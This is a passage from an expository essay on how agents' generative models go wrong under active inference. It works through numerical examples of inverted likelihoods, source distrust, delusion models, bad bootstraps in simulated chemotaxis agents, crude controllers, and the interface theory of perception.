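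Such work may also show that a bias lies outside the prior. People tend to overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Fisher, Whyte and Hohwy (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias*, attribute this to a high-precision likelihood that favours positive outcomes, although it looks like the effect of an optimistic prior. They simulate how bad experiences during development could remove the bias, how the resulting differences appear in a standard test of belief updating, and how optimism affects choices between two uncertain options. Their proposal could help explain why optimism often outlasts disappointment, because a biased likelihood changes how much each piece of bad news counts, whereas an optimistic prior would lose its influence as bad news accumulated.

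## The likelihood: how evidence is read

The likelihood determines which state each observation supports, so an agent with a wrong likelihood misinterprets its observations. Observations can correct a wrong prior, but if the agent never revises a wrong likelihood, more data can make its beliefs worse.

### An inverted likelihood

Many Bulgarians shake their heads for yes and nod for no. Suppose a man who doesn't know this moves to Bulgaria. He cooks dinner for his wife's parents every Sunday and always asks whether they enjoyed it. They like his cooking (s = 1), though not every dish, so they shake their heads (o = 1) on 70% of Sundays and nod on the rest. He thinks a shake means no, so in his model a shake has a probability of 0.3 if they like his cooking and 0.7 if they dislike it (s = 0).

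Each shake changes his log odds that they like his cooking by ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847, and each nod changes them by +0.847. On an average Sunday, the change is

0.7 × (−0.847) + 0.3 × 0.847 = −0.339

If he starts with even odds and sees 14 shakes and six nods in 20 weeks, he will think they are 879 times as likely to dislike his cooking as to like it.

Even if he had started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, those 20 dinners would have brought him almost to even odds.

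Meanwhile, his predictions improve until no model of their answers could do better. Once he is certain that they dislike his cooking, he expects a shake with a probability of 0.7, which is the true frequency, and his average surprisal equals the entropy of their answers, 0.611 nats.

Learning the likelihood from the same answers wouldn't help him either. Under the counting rule that Da Costa and colleagues describe, he counts each answer towards the state he thinks likely. He would therefore count nearly all the answers towards "dislike", and 70% of them would be shakes, as he expected. Every dinner would make him more confident in his reading of the gestures.

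Swapping the names of his two states would make his model correct, but his mistake is more than a wrong name, because the states are connected with more than head movements. He wants his guests to enjoy themselves, and he thinks that they don't. If he announced that he was giving up cooking, his model would predict relief, so he would be surprised when they protested.

A second kind of evidence could also expose the error. Suppose he knows that plates come back empty 90% of the time when people like his cooking and 20% of the time when they don't. On an average Sunday, the plates add 1.146 to his log odds and the gestures subtract 0.339, so he comes to believe the truth. He then expects a shake 30% of the time but sees one 70% of the time, which raises the average surprisal of the answers to 0.950 nats. He could reduce it by learning what a shake means. But if guests emptied their plates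 60% of the time when they liked the food and 50% when they didn't, the plates would add only 0.020 to his log odds. The gestures would outweigh the plates, so he would wrongly conclude that his guests disliked the food, and this error would raise his average surprisal by only 0.020 nats a week.

### Misjudged accuracy

An agent can also know which hypothesis its evidence supports and still misjudge how strongly. If the man understood the gestures but thought them only 60% reliable, his log odds would rise by 0.162 a week instead of 0.339. If he thought them 90% reliable, they would rise by 0.879. He would reach the truth in both cases if he kept asking, but an agent that must use resources to gather evidence risks stopping too soon.

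Cooper and Velasquez (2026) tested this in simulation in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the true state, and the ρ stands for an extra reward that depends on the agent's beliefs. Their main result is that, for certain tasks, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising reward plus expected information gain, with equal weight on each when information is measured in nats.

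In Cooper and Velasquez's Tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, losing 1 point each time, and hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the other. In their Diagnosis task, the agent has to identify one of four conditions using two tests, each 80% accurate. It loses 1 point each time it uses a test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 50 for a wrong one. Cooper and Velasquez gave the agent a false belief about the accuracy of its evidence and ran 2,500 episodes at each setting.

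| Believed minus true accuracy | Tiger: correct | Tiger: average points | Diagnosis: correct | Diagnosis: average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.15 | 99.4% | 5.11 | 89.1% | −2.36 |
| −0.05 | 99.6% | 5.46 | 97.5% | −1.11 |
| 0 | 99.6% | 5.32 | 97.4% | −1.36 |
| +0.05 | 96.7% | 3.66 | 88.8% | −2.62 |
| +0.10 | 97.2% | 4.30 | 89.0% | −2.52 |

Cooper and Velasquez conclude that overestimating accuracy does more harm than underestimating it, because an overconfident agent commits itself on too little evidence. The Tiger results support this, but the Diagnosis results are more mixed. An overestimate of 0.05 lowers the agent's performance by 8.6 percentage points, while an underestimate of 0.05 has no effect. But an underestimate of 0.15 does about as much damage as either of the overestimates tested. They tested no overestimate above 0.10, so the 0.15 underestimate can't be compared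 with an overestimate of the same size.

An agent that listens until one door is three reports ahead will choose correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 97.0% for one that stops at a lead of two. All five Tiger results are close to one of these figures. The overconfident agents therefore seem to have stopped at a lead of two, which would also explain why the larger overestimate did no more harm than the smaller one.

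In the Diagnosis task, waiting for a lead of three on both tests gives 96.9% correct answers, and waiting for a lead of two gives 88.6%. The agent that underestimated its tests by 0.15 seems to have stopped at two as well. It was probably unsure of the answer but expected too little from another test to make it worth running.

Cooper and Velasquez also suggest that the drive to gain information partly protects an agent with a wrong model, but their results give this little support. When the agent knew the true accuracy, it got 97.4% of diagnoses right, against 89.0% for an agent that planned only for reward. With an overestimate of 0.10, the figures were 89.0% and 87.9%, so the advantage fell from 8.4 percentage points to 1.1.

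This is to be expected, because the agent uses the same wrong likelihood to calculate how much it will learn. After two reports in favour of the same door, an agent that knows its hearing is 85% accurate has 0.135 nats of uncertainty left. An agent that believes its hearing is 95% accurate has 0.019 nats left. It can't expect to gain more information than that, so its overconfidence also makes it less curious.

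### When doubt falls on the source

Cooper and Velasquez's agents never reconsidered how accurate their evidence was. An agent that does reconsider this can learn about a claim and its source together, but it may respond to good evidence by trusting the source less.

Suppose a man who drives over a bridge every day thinks there is a probability of 0.01 that it is unsafe. A neighbour tells him that it is. He thinks the neighbour is equally likely to be reliable, and so right 90% of the time, or to be guessing at random. The neighbour would then call an unsafe bridge unsafe with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and a safe one unsafe with a probability of 0.3. The man's new belief is

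0.01 × 0.7 / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.023

The probability he gives to the neighbour being reliable changes much more, falling from 0.5 to 0.18. The bridge is probably safe, so a reliable neighbour would have called it unsafe with a probability of only 0.108, while a guesser would have done so with a probability of 0.5.

This is reasonable so far, and further warnings can still persuade him. If he judges each new person separately, every warning multiplies the odds by 7/3, and the sixth takes his belief past 0.5. Now suppose he also assigns a probability of 0.01 to the ferry company having paid all these people. If it has, each of them would call the bridge unsafe 90% of the time, whatever its condition.

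| People who have called the bridge unsafe | Belief that it is unsafe, with separate doubts only | Belief that it is unsafe, with the added suspicion | Belief that the ferry company has paid them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.411 | 0.173 | 0.593 |
| 6 | 0.620 | 0.169 | 0.739 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.083 | 0.924 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.016 | 0.994 |

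If the bridge is unsafe and everyone he asks is reliable, his false belief survives 20 honest warnings, even though he follows Bayes' rule at every step. His model treats each person's reliability as a separate coin toss, so it gives 20 reliable people in a row a probability of about one in a million. The bribery theory requires only one assumption, which has a probability of one in a hundred. As more people agree, bribery becomes the better explanation, and if they were bribed, their answers are not evidence about the bridge. The occasional person who calls the bridge safe won't correct his belief, since reliable and bribed witnesses would both do so 10% of the time.

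Philosophers of science call an assumption like the bribery theory an auxiliary hypothesis. *When Rituals Fail* applies Gershman's proposal that it can be rational to protect a strong belief with such a hypothesis. In its example, a rainmaking ritual brings no rain, and the community concludes that somebody has broken a taboo.

Suppose they give a probability of 0.95 to the ritual's being effective and 0.3 to a broken taboo. If the ritual is effective and nobody has broken a taboo, it always rains. In all other cases, it rains 20% of the time. After a dry day, their belief in the ritual falls only to 0.85, while their belief in a broken taboo rises to 0.90. A student who measures the boiling point of water as 80 degrees reasons the same way when she correctly blames the thermometer. So we can't tell from the updating alone whether an excuse is good, because that depends on whether there is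 other evidence for it.

Doubts of this kind can also prevent people from ever agreeing. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a result by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz about two people who see the same endless series of signals. If both are certain how the signals arise, and the signals can distinguish the possible states, each expects them to agree eventually. An arbitrarily small uncertainty about how the signals arise can remove this guarantee. In one example, the two people end up with different beliefs whatever signals they see, because any series that one finds informative seems worthless to the other.

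It can be just as hard to discover that a source is useless. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) finds that people are sure to learn whether their source is informative only if a worthless one would keep them disagreeing for ever. That happens when a worthless source produces extreme signals often enough. If people with a worthless source could come to agree by chance, they might never learn that it was worthless.

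### Learned precision

Active inference usually treats the strength of evidence as precision. According to Friston (2022), in *Computational psychiatry*, the brain has to predict how reliable its signals will be as well as what they will be. When it expects a prediction error to be precise, it gives the error more weight by making the neurons that carry it more excitable. Friston identifies this process with attention. He also links different kinds of precision with chemicals in the brain: acetylcholine with the reliability of observations, noradrenaline with the predictability of changes in the world, and dopamine with confidence in plans.

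An agent that learns precision has to decide why an observation surprised it. The person in the earlier example expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and reads 26 on a thermometer. If she gives the thermometer a variance of 1, the surprisal of the reading is 5.32 nats. She could reduce this to 3.21 nats by deciding that the thermometer is poor, with a variance of 32, and her estimate of the temperature would then be 20.7. She could also decide that the thermometer is fine but that room temperature varies more than she thought, with a variance of 35. This would also reduce the surprisal to 3.21 nats, because the two variances again add up to 36, but her estimate would be 25.8.

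Both revisions lower free energy equally well, but one leads her to ignore the thermometer and the other to trust it. More readings would help her choose between them, because random errors vary from one reading to the next, whereas a warm room raises every reading. But a thermometer above a radiator also reads consistently high, and if her model includes random errors but no constant ones, she will learn to trust it.

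### Delusions and aberrant precision

Delusions are an obvious test for these ideas, since psychiatrists define them as beliefs that don't yield to contrary evidence. Friston argues that all psychopathology is false inference. Delusions and hallucinations would be false positives, in which the brain infers something that isn't there, while neglect of one side of space would be a false negative. He even counts difficulty starting movements in Parkinson's disease as false inference.

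He later qualifies this to mean that every symptom must involve abnormal belief updating at some level. Because any probability distribution in the brain counts as a belief, it is hard to imagine a symptom that wouldn't fit. The theory becomes testable only when somebody specifies which precision is wrong and whether it is too high or too low.

*A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual proposal that a patient's brain gives too little precision to its priors or too much to its senses. Under this proposal, ordinary events produce strong prediction errors, which feel strange and important, and the patient adopts a delusion to explain them. This could explain how a delusion begins, but it makes the delusion's persistence puzzling, because a brain with weak priors ought to abandon a false belief easily.

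Some theorists reply that a delusion forms while the patient's model is uncertain and becomes a strong prior later. Others think priors are too weak at the lower levels of the brain's hierarchy, which deal with concrete features of the world, and too strong at the higher levels, which deal with abstract beliefs. Lincoln and colleagues object that neither reply explains why only some people's beliefs become immune to evidence. They also ask why precision should go wrong in opposite directions at different levels, and why the fault doesn't distort many more beliefs.

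They mention patients with the Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced somebody close to them. Some of these patients briefly realise that the belief is false. If high-level beliefs shape perception, that insight should change how the person appears to them and help them give up the delusion, but it doesn't.

### Habits of thought

In *Everything is connected*, Adams, Vincent and colleagues (2022) try to show how an agent with imprecise evidence can still become certain. They simulate an agent playing 250 rounds of a card game. In each round, an adviser recommends a blue or a green card, the agent chooses one, and it then learns whether its choice was correct. The agent also decides whether to trust the adviser. Each time it distrusts him, it strengthens its prior for doing so again, whether or not the result was good. Adams and colleagues call this a mental habit.

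In the four runs below, the adviser gives mostly bad advice for 125 rounds and mostly good advice for the next 125, so a fixed opinion of him would be wrong about half the time.

| Reliability the agent attributes to feedback | Forms habits easily | Negative mood | Rounds with a false belief about the adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Yes | No | None |
| 0.75 | Yes | No | 41.2% |
| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 45.2% |
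| 0.6 | No | No | None |

If an agent thinks feedback is 75% reliable, favourable feedback triples the odds that the adviser is trustworthy. Once habit has pushed the prior probability that he is trustworthy below 0.25, favourable feedback can't raise it above 0.5. The agent in the second run reaches this point after about 40 rounds. The agent in the last run thinks feedback is even less reliable but forms no habit, so its prior stays near 0.5 and weak evidence is enough for it to keep judging the adviser correctly.

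The model represents mood as an expectation of being calm or agitated. An agent with a negative mood expects agitation, which its model links to distrust, and this expectation makes it more certain of its false beliefs. Only the third run meets the study's criteria for a delusion, which require false beliefs to be frequent, confident and persistent.

Adams and colleagues then simulated 972 agents with varied settings, again with an adviser who changed, and 31 of them developed delusions. Low confidence in feedback was the strongest predictor of how delusional an agent became, followed by high policy precision, which is the agent's confidence in its own plans. The direction of an agent's mood had little effect on how often it was wrong, but largely determined whether it wrongly trusted or wrongly distrusted the adviser.

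They also imitated the effect of antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine, by reducing policy precision once an agent had made ten false inferences. The number of deluded agents fell from 31 to 5. The agents' beliefs responded more to evidence, although their habits didn't weaken. This suggests that delusions could behave like attractors, states that a system tends to settle into and has difficulty leaving. Habit supports the belief, the belief leads to choices that strengthen the habit, and growing confidence in those choices makes the evidence count for less.

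Two features of the simulation make this outcome easier to reach. In the agent's model, deciding to distrust the adviser makes him untrustworthy, so the agent starts with a false link between its attitude and the world. The agent also treats the adviser in each round as a new person, so it can't combine weak evidence from many rounds, from which it would soon learn a great deal about a single adviser. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that people who play this game learn about the adviser over time, and they expect a model with such learning to give similar results. They haven't shown this in the simulation, and that omission matters a good deal for a theory of why evidence fails to correct a belief.

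### Patients and rival explanations

The patient studies that Adams and colleagues review only partly support the precision account. People with schizophrenia tend to revise their beliefs more than other people do after unexpected information, and less after expected information, which is consistent with an imprecise model of the world. But some studies find that these tendencies are associated with delusions and others find no relationship, so they may be a feature of schizophrenia more generally.

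The theory's flexibility also makes it hard to test. Earlier work attributed schizophrenia to weak priors, whereas Adams and colleagues attribute it to a weak likelihood. They argue the two explanations are compatible, because the likelihood in their model covers the whole hierarchy of the earlier models, including the lower-level priors. If they are right, the same patient data could count as evidence for either description.

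Lincoln and colleagues found 74 models that address why delusions last, but only two focus on that question. They sorted the models into six groups: 18 Bayesian, 25 cognitive-behavioural, 11 neurobiological, 8 motivational, 6 based on associative learning and 6 social. Many don't require a fault in precision.

According to the two-factor theory of Coltheart and colleagues, one impairment prompts the delusional idea and another prevents the patient from rejecting it. In the Capgras delusion, the first could be a disconnection between face recognition and the bodily response to a familiar person. The second is damage to the right frontal cortex, which stops the patient from using new evidence to revise the belief.

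According to learning theories, even a frightening explanation is rewarding because it relieves confusion, and this relief could reinforce it. Reminders of a delusion may also strengthen the memory of it when they should weaken it. Motivational theories hold that a delusion may protect a person's self-esteem or sense of control. Someone may also keep a persecutory belief because dismissing a real enemy would be more dangerous than fearing an imaginary one. Social theories emphasise isolation, which leaves a person with nobody to correct them. Many models add that patients avoid situations that could prove them wrong.

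These explanations have weaknesses too. Delusions often make people lose their work and relationships, which is a lot of harm in exchange for some relief. Avoidance can't explain why delusions persist in patients who continue to see other people. Healthy people also cling to false beliefs, so a lasting false belief doesn't require a serious impairment.

Lincoln and colleagues conclude that patient data don't fully support the causal claims of any of the models. Most of the proposed factors correlate with delusions, but to show that a deficit or bias maintains them, researchers would have to reduce it and find that the delusions weakened. Lincoln and colleagues know of no deficit or bias for which anyone has done this. Treatments that help patients give up avoidance and other safety behaviours have had promising results, which is indirect evidence that these behaviours help maintain delusions.

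They also think that even all the models combined can't explain why the same delusion often returns after a period of recovery. The habit account could help explain this, since old habits tend to come back when people return to the settings where they formed them. Researchers could also test the account in patients. If antipsychotics work by reducing confidence in plans, the drugs should mainly change how patients respond to evidence about the plan they already favour. The better-known theory, that these drugs stop irrelevant events from seeming important, predicts a larger effect on how patients respond to evidence about the alternatives.

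## How an agent's own actions shape its model

The argument from learning concerned a passive observer. An agent that acts uses its model to choose an action, the action affects what it observes next, and it then revises the model to fit that observation. Ramstead and colleagues describe this circle by saying that the causes of sensory input depend on action, which depends on inference.

The circle changes how much each error matters. Let f(a) be the share of the time that an agent takes action a, p*(o|a) the true probability of an observation after that action, and p(o|a) its probability under the agent's model. If what the agent observes depends only on its latest action, then

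average surprisal = Σ f(a) ( H[p*(o|a)] + KL[p*(o|a) || p(o|a)] )

Each divergence is now weighted by how often the agent takes the corresponding action, so an error about an action it never takes adds nothing to its average surprisal. The agent can therefore lower its average surprisal either by correcting an error or by taking the affected action less often.

Sometimes an agent samples only a small part of its environment. A woman who swims at six every morning because she starts work at eight, not to avoid the crowds, will come to think of the pool as almost empty. If her model leaves out the time of day, her estimate of how busy the pool is in general will be wrong, and each quiet morning will make her more confident in it.

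An agent may also avoid observations that would refute its model. Suppose a restaurant serves a good dinner on 70% of nights, while a diner's own cooking turns out well half the time. She starts by treating every success rate for the restaurant as equally likely, and she keeps going as long as her estimate is at least 0.5. She therefore gives up the first time bad dinners outnumber good ones. The chance that this ever happens is 0.3/0.7, so three diners in seven end up avoiding a restaurant that is better than their own cooking. If the restaurant were good on only 30% of nights, every diner would eventually find out, because an estimate that is too high leads to more visits. An estimate that is too low can last indefinitely because the diner stops making the visits that would correct it.

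Finally, an agent can change the world to fit its expectations. Suppose a man believes a new colleague is cold and will reply in a friendly way only 20% of the time, no matter how he greets her, so he greets her curtly. In fact, she gives a friendly reply to 90% of warm greetings and 20% of curt ones. Unlike the diner, he gets fresh evidence every day, and all of it fits his model. His model is wrong only about how she would reply to a warm greeting.

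Groups can do this too. *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019) describes how people's repeated actions leave cues in their surroundings that guide others' actions. People who expect the way to the station to run across a lawn wear a track in the grass, which newcomers follow and deepen. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* similarly describes the environment as accumulating traces of what people do. Constant and colleagues compare an agent that seeks out what it expects to a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they add that this works only if the environment can fulfil the expectation. If a river blocked the way to the station, for example, walking that way would not create a bridge.

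### Learning to climb a chemical gradient

In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated this loop with an agent loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium finds food by running forward when the concentration of a chemical rises in the direction it faces and tumbling into a new direction when the concentration falls.

The simulated agent moves through a space with a single chemical source. At each step it observes only whether the gradient ahead is positive or negative. It can run, which moves it forward by one unit, or tumble, which turns it to face a random direction. Its model has two hidden states, a positive and a negative gradient, and does not include the position of the agent or the source. The likelihood is correct and fixed. The agent has to learn the probability of each gradient at the next step, given the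 current gradient and the action it takes, and it starts with random values for these probabilities.

Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. A goal-directed agent chose actions it expected to lead to positive gradients, which its preference prior favoured. An information-seeking agent chose actions it expected to teach it most about the probabilities in its model. A third agent minimised expected free energy, which combined both aims, and a fourth acted at random.

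To measure performance, they stopped the learning and placed each agent 400 units from the source for 1,000 steps. All the agents minimised expected free energy during this test, so any difference in the results came from the models. Under their own strategy, the explorers would have had no reason to approach the source. To measure accuracy, they calculated each model's KL divergence from a reference model of the same form, trained on unlimited data about every action in every state. They averaged both measures over 300 models for each strategy and length of training.

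| Strategy during learning | Accuracy of the whole model | Performance in the test | Agents with no real progress towards the source after 4,000 steps of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-directed | Lowest | Little better than before learning | 36% |
| Information-seeking | Highest, level with random | Good, but needs more learning | None |
| Both | In between | Good after the least learning | None |
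| Random | Highest, level with information-seeking | Good, but needs more learning | None |

In the last column, progress means ending a 1,000-step test more than 50 units closer to the source. Random action did as well as deliberate exploration because there was so little to explore. In another experiment with many more states, the information-seeking agent learned a considerably more accurate model than the random agent did.

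### Bad bootstraps

Tschantz and colleagues call the failure of the goal-directed agents a "bad bootstrap". An agent that starts with a poor model chooses poor actions, and the data from those actions entrench the model. Extending the learning period from 4,000 to 10,000 steps made no difference.

One of the failed agents tumbled constantly, even when it was already facing the source. According to its model, running up a positive gradient was less likely than tumbling to lead to another positive gradient. Because the agent never ran in that situation, it never corrected this error.

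More learning doesn't help, as a rough example shows. A tumble leaves the agent facing a random direction, so the next gradient will be positive about half the time, whereas an agent that runs up a positive gradient will almost always find another. Suppose that, when facing the source, the agent initially puts the probability of a positive gradient next at 0.4 if it runs and 0.7 if it tumbles. It tumbles, and its estimate for tumbling falls towards the true value of 0.5. This is still above 0.4, so it keeps tumbling. Its model is now correct about tumbling, the only action it takes when facing the source, but its estimate for running stays wrong. If that estimate had started at 0.6, the agent would have tried running once its estimate for tumbling fell below 0.6, and would have corrected the error.

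This reasoning also predicts roughly how many agents should fail. An agent that always takes the action it rates higher gets stuck if its starting value for running is below both 0.5 and its starting value for tumbling. If the two starting values are independent and equally likely to fall on either side of 0.5, at least one is below 0.5 in three cases out of four, and running has the lower value in half of those. That gives 3/8, or 37.5%, which is close to the 36% in the simulation, so unlucky starting values alone may explain the failures.

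Tschantz and colleagues then gave one of the failed models to an agent that minimised expected free energy. It also tumbled for about the first 900 steps. As it learned about tumbling, there was less left to learn, until it expected to learn enough from running to try it. From its first runs, it learned that running keeps the gradient positive, and after that it ran to achieve its goal.

This escape depends on how the agent weighs information against its preferences. Tschantz and colleagues multiplied the preference term by 1/10 to keep the two terms within the same range. If the agent preferred positive gradients strongly enough, the information it expected to gain from running might never outweigh the expected loss, in which case it would keep tumbling.

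### Whether the inaccuracy helped

The agents that learned to reach the source fastest had less accurate models than the agents that only explored. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that the faster learners' models supported adaptive behaviour "because of" their inaccuracy.

The detailed results support the weaker claim that an agent with a limited number of steps does better to spend them on what it needs to know. The agents that combined both aims spent much of their time running up positive gradients, and they learned more about this transition than the other agents did. They learned less about the transitions that matter little for reaching the source, which lowered their overall score. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preferences and trained new agents to seek negative gradients, the goal-directed agents and those with both aims learned most about running in negative gradients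 instead. Knowing less about the other transitions is still a drawback, and nothing in the experiment suggests that correcting those probabilities would have made the agents worse at finding the source.

Tschantz and colleagues give another reason for saying that falsehood helps. In the agent's prior, positive gradients are more probable than negative ones, which is false until the agent acts to make it true. But this prior encodes the agent's preferences, so it need not be what the agent predicts.

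After 300 steps of learning, the researchers tested how well each agent predicted the consequences of its own chosen actions and of random actions. The goal-directed agents had the least accurate models overall, but they made the smallest errors about their own chosen actions. The information-seeking agents made the largest errors about theirs, because they kept choosing actions they did not yet understand. Judging the models only by errors on the agents' own chosen actions would therefore have made the goal-directed agents' models look the most accurate.

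Goal-directed learning could also lead to simpler models. Tschantz and colleagues removed one parameter at a time and counted it as redundant if the model then had more evidence in its favour. The models of agents with both aims had the largest number of redundant parameters, followed by those of the goal-directed agents. These models would become simpler only if the agents deleted these parameters, which the simulated agents didn't do.

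### Control with a crude model

An agent can also succeed with a model that its designer never meant to resemble the environment. Baltieri and Buckley (2017), in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, simulated a wheeled vehicle that drives towards a light, much like the cart whose sensors drive its wheels. The vehicle has two light sensors and two that measure how fast its wheels turn. Its model has a hidden state for each of these four readings, and a prior that links each wheel's speed to the brightness on the opposite side. The model has no variable for the position of the vehicle or the light.

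When the light is to the left, the left sensor gives the higher reading. The prior then leads the vehicle to believe that its right wheel is turning fast, which is false at first. Because the vehicle gives low precision to the signal that the wheel is slow, it keeps the belief and speeds up the wheel until the belief is true. The faster right wheel turns the vehicle left, towards the light.

In Baltieri and Buckley's simulations, free energy reached its minimum after about 0.05 seconds, although the vehicle took about two seconds to reach the light. The model contained no target, so free energy depended only on whether the wheels' motion matched the sensor readings. Baltieri and Buckley also changed the links between light and wheels to make vehicles that moved away from the light or slowed down beside it. Free energy fell in these vehicles too, as soon as the wheels followed the new rule,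 so its value did not show whether a vehicle was heading towards the light or away from it.

In another test, the wheel sensors had high precision and the prior had low precision. The vehicle then correctly estimated the light and that its wheels were still, and it stayed where it was.

Baltieri and Buckley acknowledge that their vehicle arguably lacks a generative model in the strict sense, since it can't produce predictions that match its sensory data. Its abilities are also narrow. For example, it would need another prior, such as a target brightness, to stop at a certain distance from the lamp, and they leave this to future work.

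Engineers have long relied on controllers that use similarly little information about their environment. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, interpret such controllers as active inference agents with simple linear models. They were interested in PID control partly because simple molecular systems can carry it out, and because researchers increasingly use it to explain how bacteria and amoebae follow chemicals.

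Cruise control shows what such a controller can do without a model of the road. Suppose a car needs 20 percentage points more throttle to hold 100 km/h on a hill than on the flat. A controller that adds two points for each km/h below 100 will settle at 90 km/h on the hill, because a shortfall of 10 km/h produces the extra 20 points. If the controller also adds throttle in proportion to the total of past shortfalls, that total keeps growing until the car is back at 100. The controller corrects for a headwind or a heavy trailer in the same way, without distinguishing one cause from another.

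Even this controller gains some information about its surroundings. Once the speed is steady, the accumulated total shows how much extra throttle the car needs. If only a hill could cause that need, an observer could estimate the slope from the total. This fits the more modest version of the structural view, on which a model has to match only what the agent must track to succeed.

### Agents that repeat what they can predict

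The bacterium that tumbled for ever was wrong about how to reach its goal. An agent can also get stuck because it seeks predictability itself. In a supplementary experiment, *Deep Active Inference* (2017) describes a simulated agent that uses action only to reduce surprise about its own position and movement. After 30,000 training steps it was still at its starting point, had no recognisable strategy and had failed to learn about its environment.

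Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, report a more surprising case, because their agent was supposed to be curious. They built neural-network agents that saw images of a simple shape and could move it up, down, left or right. An agent earned a reward for moving the shape across the bottom of the image, with a higher reward the closer the shape was to the correct corner. It lost a point if the shape hadn't crossed after 50 moves.

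An agent that moved at random learned to predict the images very well but finished with a total reward of about −7,000. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which has no model of the environment, earned about 50,000. An agent that learned a model while pursuing only the reward also solved the task, but its predictions were visibly worse than the random agent's. Champion and colleagues suggest that earning rewards conflicts with learning to predict the images, because actions that earn rewards provide less varied data.

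With a term for information gain added to its reward, the agent minimised expected free energy. It stopped solving the task and moved the shape down almost every time. Its network for predicting the effects of actions made confident predictions about moving down and uncertain ones about the other three directions, which the agent had hardly tried. In another test, agents trained for 200,000 steps on reward alone and then received a small share of the information term. Even a 1% share drastically reduced their rewards. Yet nearly all of these agents lowered their variational free energy.

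This happened because of how Champion and colleagues calculated the term. Expected free energy should be lower when the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs, but in their calculation it was higher the more the agent's predicted belief diverged from its belief after seeing the next image. The agent could therefore keep it low by choosing an action whose effects it could already predict. It chose down because shapes on the left and right were equally common, so crossing the bottom line earned a reward of zero on average, whereas the agent usually ran out of time if it moved in another direction.

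The woman in the ground-floor flat would make the same mistake with this formula. The formula adds the average divergence of her prior from her later belief, 0.352 nats, instead of subtracting the 0.275 nats of information she expects from listening. Listening would then score 0.693 + 0.352 = 1.045, against 0.693 for the loud radio, so she would turn up the radio.

This is a fault in one approximation, so it doesn't show that agents with a correct information term get stuck in this way. But the mistake is easy to make. Champion and colleagues took their formula from the deep active inference literature and found that definitions of expected free energy varied from paper to paper. They tried three alternative information terms, and none of these agents solved the task either. The alternative that came closest to rewarding a fall in uncertainty was so unstable that the agent's free energy stopped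 having a numerical value. *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* (2024), the version published in *Neural Computation*, still treats the right formulation as an open question.

### Do useful models have to be true?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes further than *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing*, which argues only that a useful model need not be a copy of the environment. According to his interface theory of perception, natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful behaviour, and these will generally not resemble the world. He compares perception to a computer desktop, where a blue rectangular icon helps people use a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. Hoffman and his collaborators support the theory with evolutionary simulations in which organisms that perceive payoffs drive out organisms that perceive the true quantities.

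Suppose an animal has to choose between two ponds, each equally likely to have any depth from 1 to 6. It can drink safely only at depths of 3 and 4, because shallower ponds are muddy and deeper ones are dangerous. The animal can tell apart only two kinds of pond. If it sees them as shallow (1 to 3) or deep (4 to 6), its perception reflects the true depth but doesn't help it choose, because one depth in three is safe in each group. If it sees them as good (3 and 4) or bad (everything else), it will choose a safe pond whenever there is one.

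The result changes if the animal also has to bathe, which requires a depth of at least 4.

| What the animal can tell apart | Chance of choosing a pond fit for drinking | Chance of choosing a pond fit for bathing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow or deep | 33% | 75% |
| Good or bad for drinking | 56% | 50% |
| All six depths | 56% | 75% |

The table also shows three assumptions in Hoffman's argument. First, the payoff must not simply rise with the true quantity. It does for bathing, where more depth is never worse, and there the animal that sees depth does better. Second, fine perception must be impossible or require extra resources, because an animal that could see all six depths without them would do as well as any other. Third, the payoff must stay the same, so that one way of grouping the ponds is always best.

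Critics have focused on this last assumption. In evolutionary simulations by Marlene Berke and colleagues, agents with several goals tended to evolve accurate perception. An animal that only drinks needs to distinguish two kinds of pond, but one that also bathes needs to distinguish four: depths 1 and 2, depth 3, depth 4, and depths 5 and 6. If it sometimes has to wade across a pond, which it can do only at depth 1, it needs to distinguish five. Each new goal may require a distinction that the earlier ones didn't. The claim that competence at many goals requires a model of the environment, as in the example of the agent and the sticky door, relies on similar reasoning.

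This reply assumes that the animal uses the same perception for every goal. If it could switch to a different grouping whenever it became thirsty or hot, no single grouping would have to be accurate. The reply also assumes that the goals are varied enough, since a hundred goals that all depend on whether the depth is 3 or 4 require no more accuracy than one of them does.

Even then, the argument shows only that the animal has to distinguish the depths. It could experience five kinds of pond as five unrelated smells and choose just as well. The order of the depths would matter if the animal had to predict how ponds change, because a pond that is drying out passes from 4 to 3 before it reaches 2. An animal that learned these transitions would have a model that matched the order of the depths, even if it still experienced them as unrelated smells.

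The chemotaxis experiment also assumes a single goal. Tschantz and colleagues trained separate agents to seek positive or negative gradients, but they never changed an agent's preferences after it had learned. They accept that many organisms' preferences change, and that a more complete model might help when a new task demands a new pattern of behaviour. If the new task uses part of an old pattern, as when somebody who can walk learns to run, they expect a narrow model to help instead, because it leaves fewer possibilities to search. An agent that had learned only to climb the gradient would have more difficulty if its preferences were reversed, because it would have to move away from the source by running in negative gradients, which it had learned to avoid.

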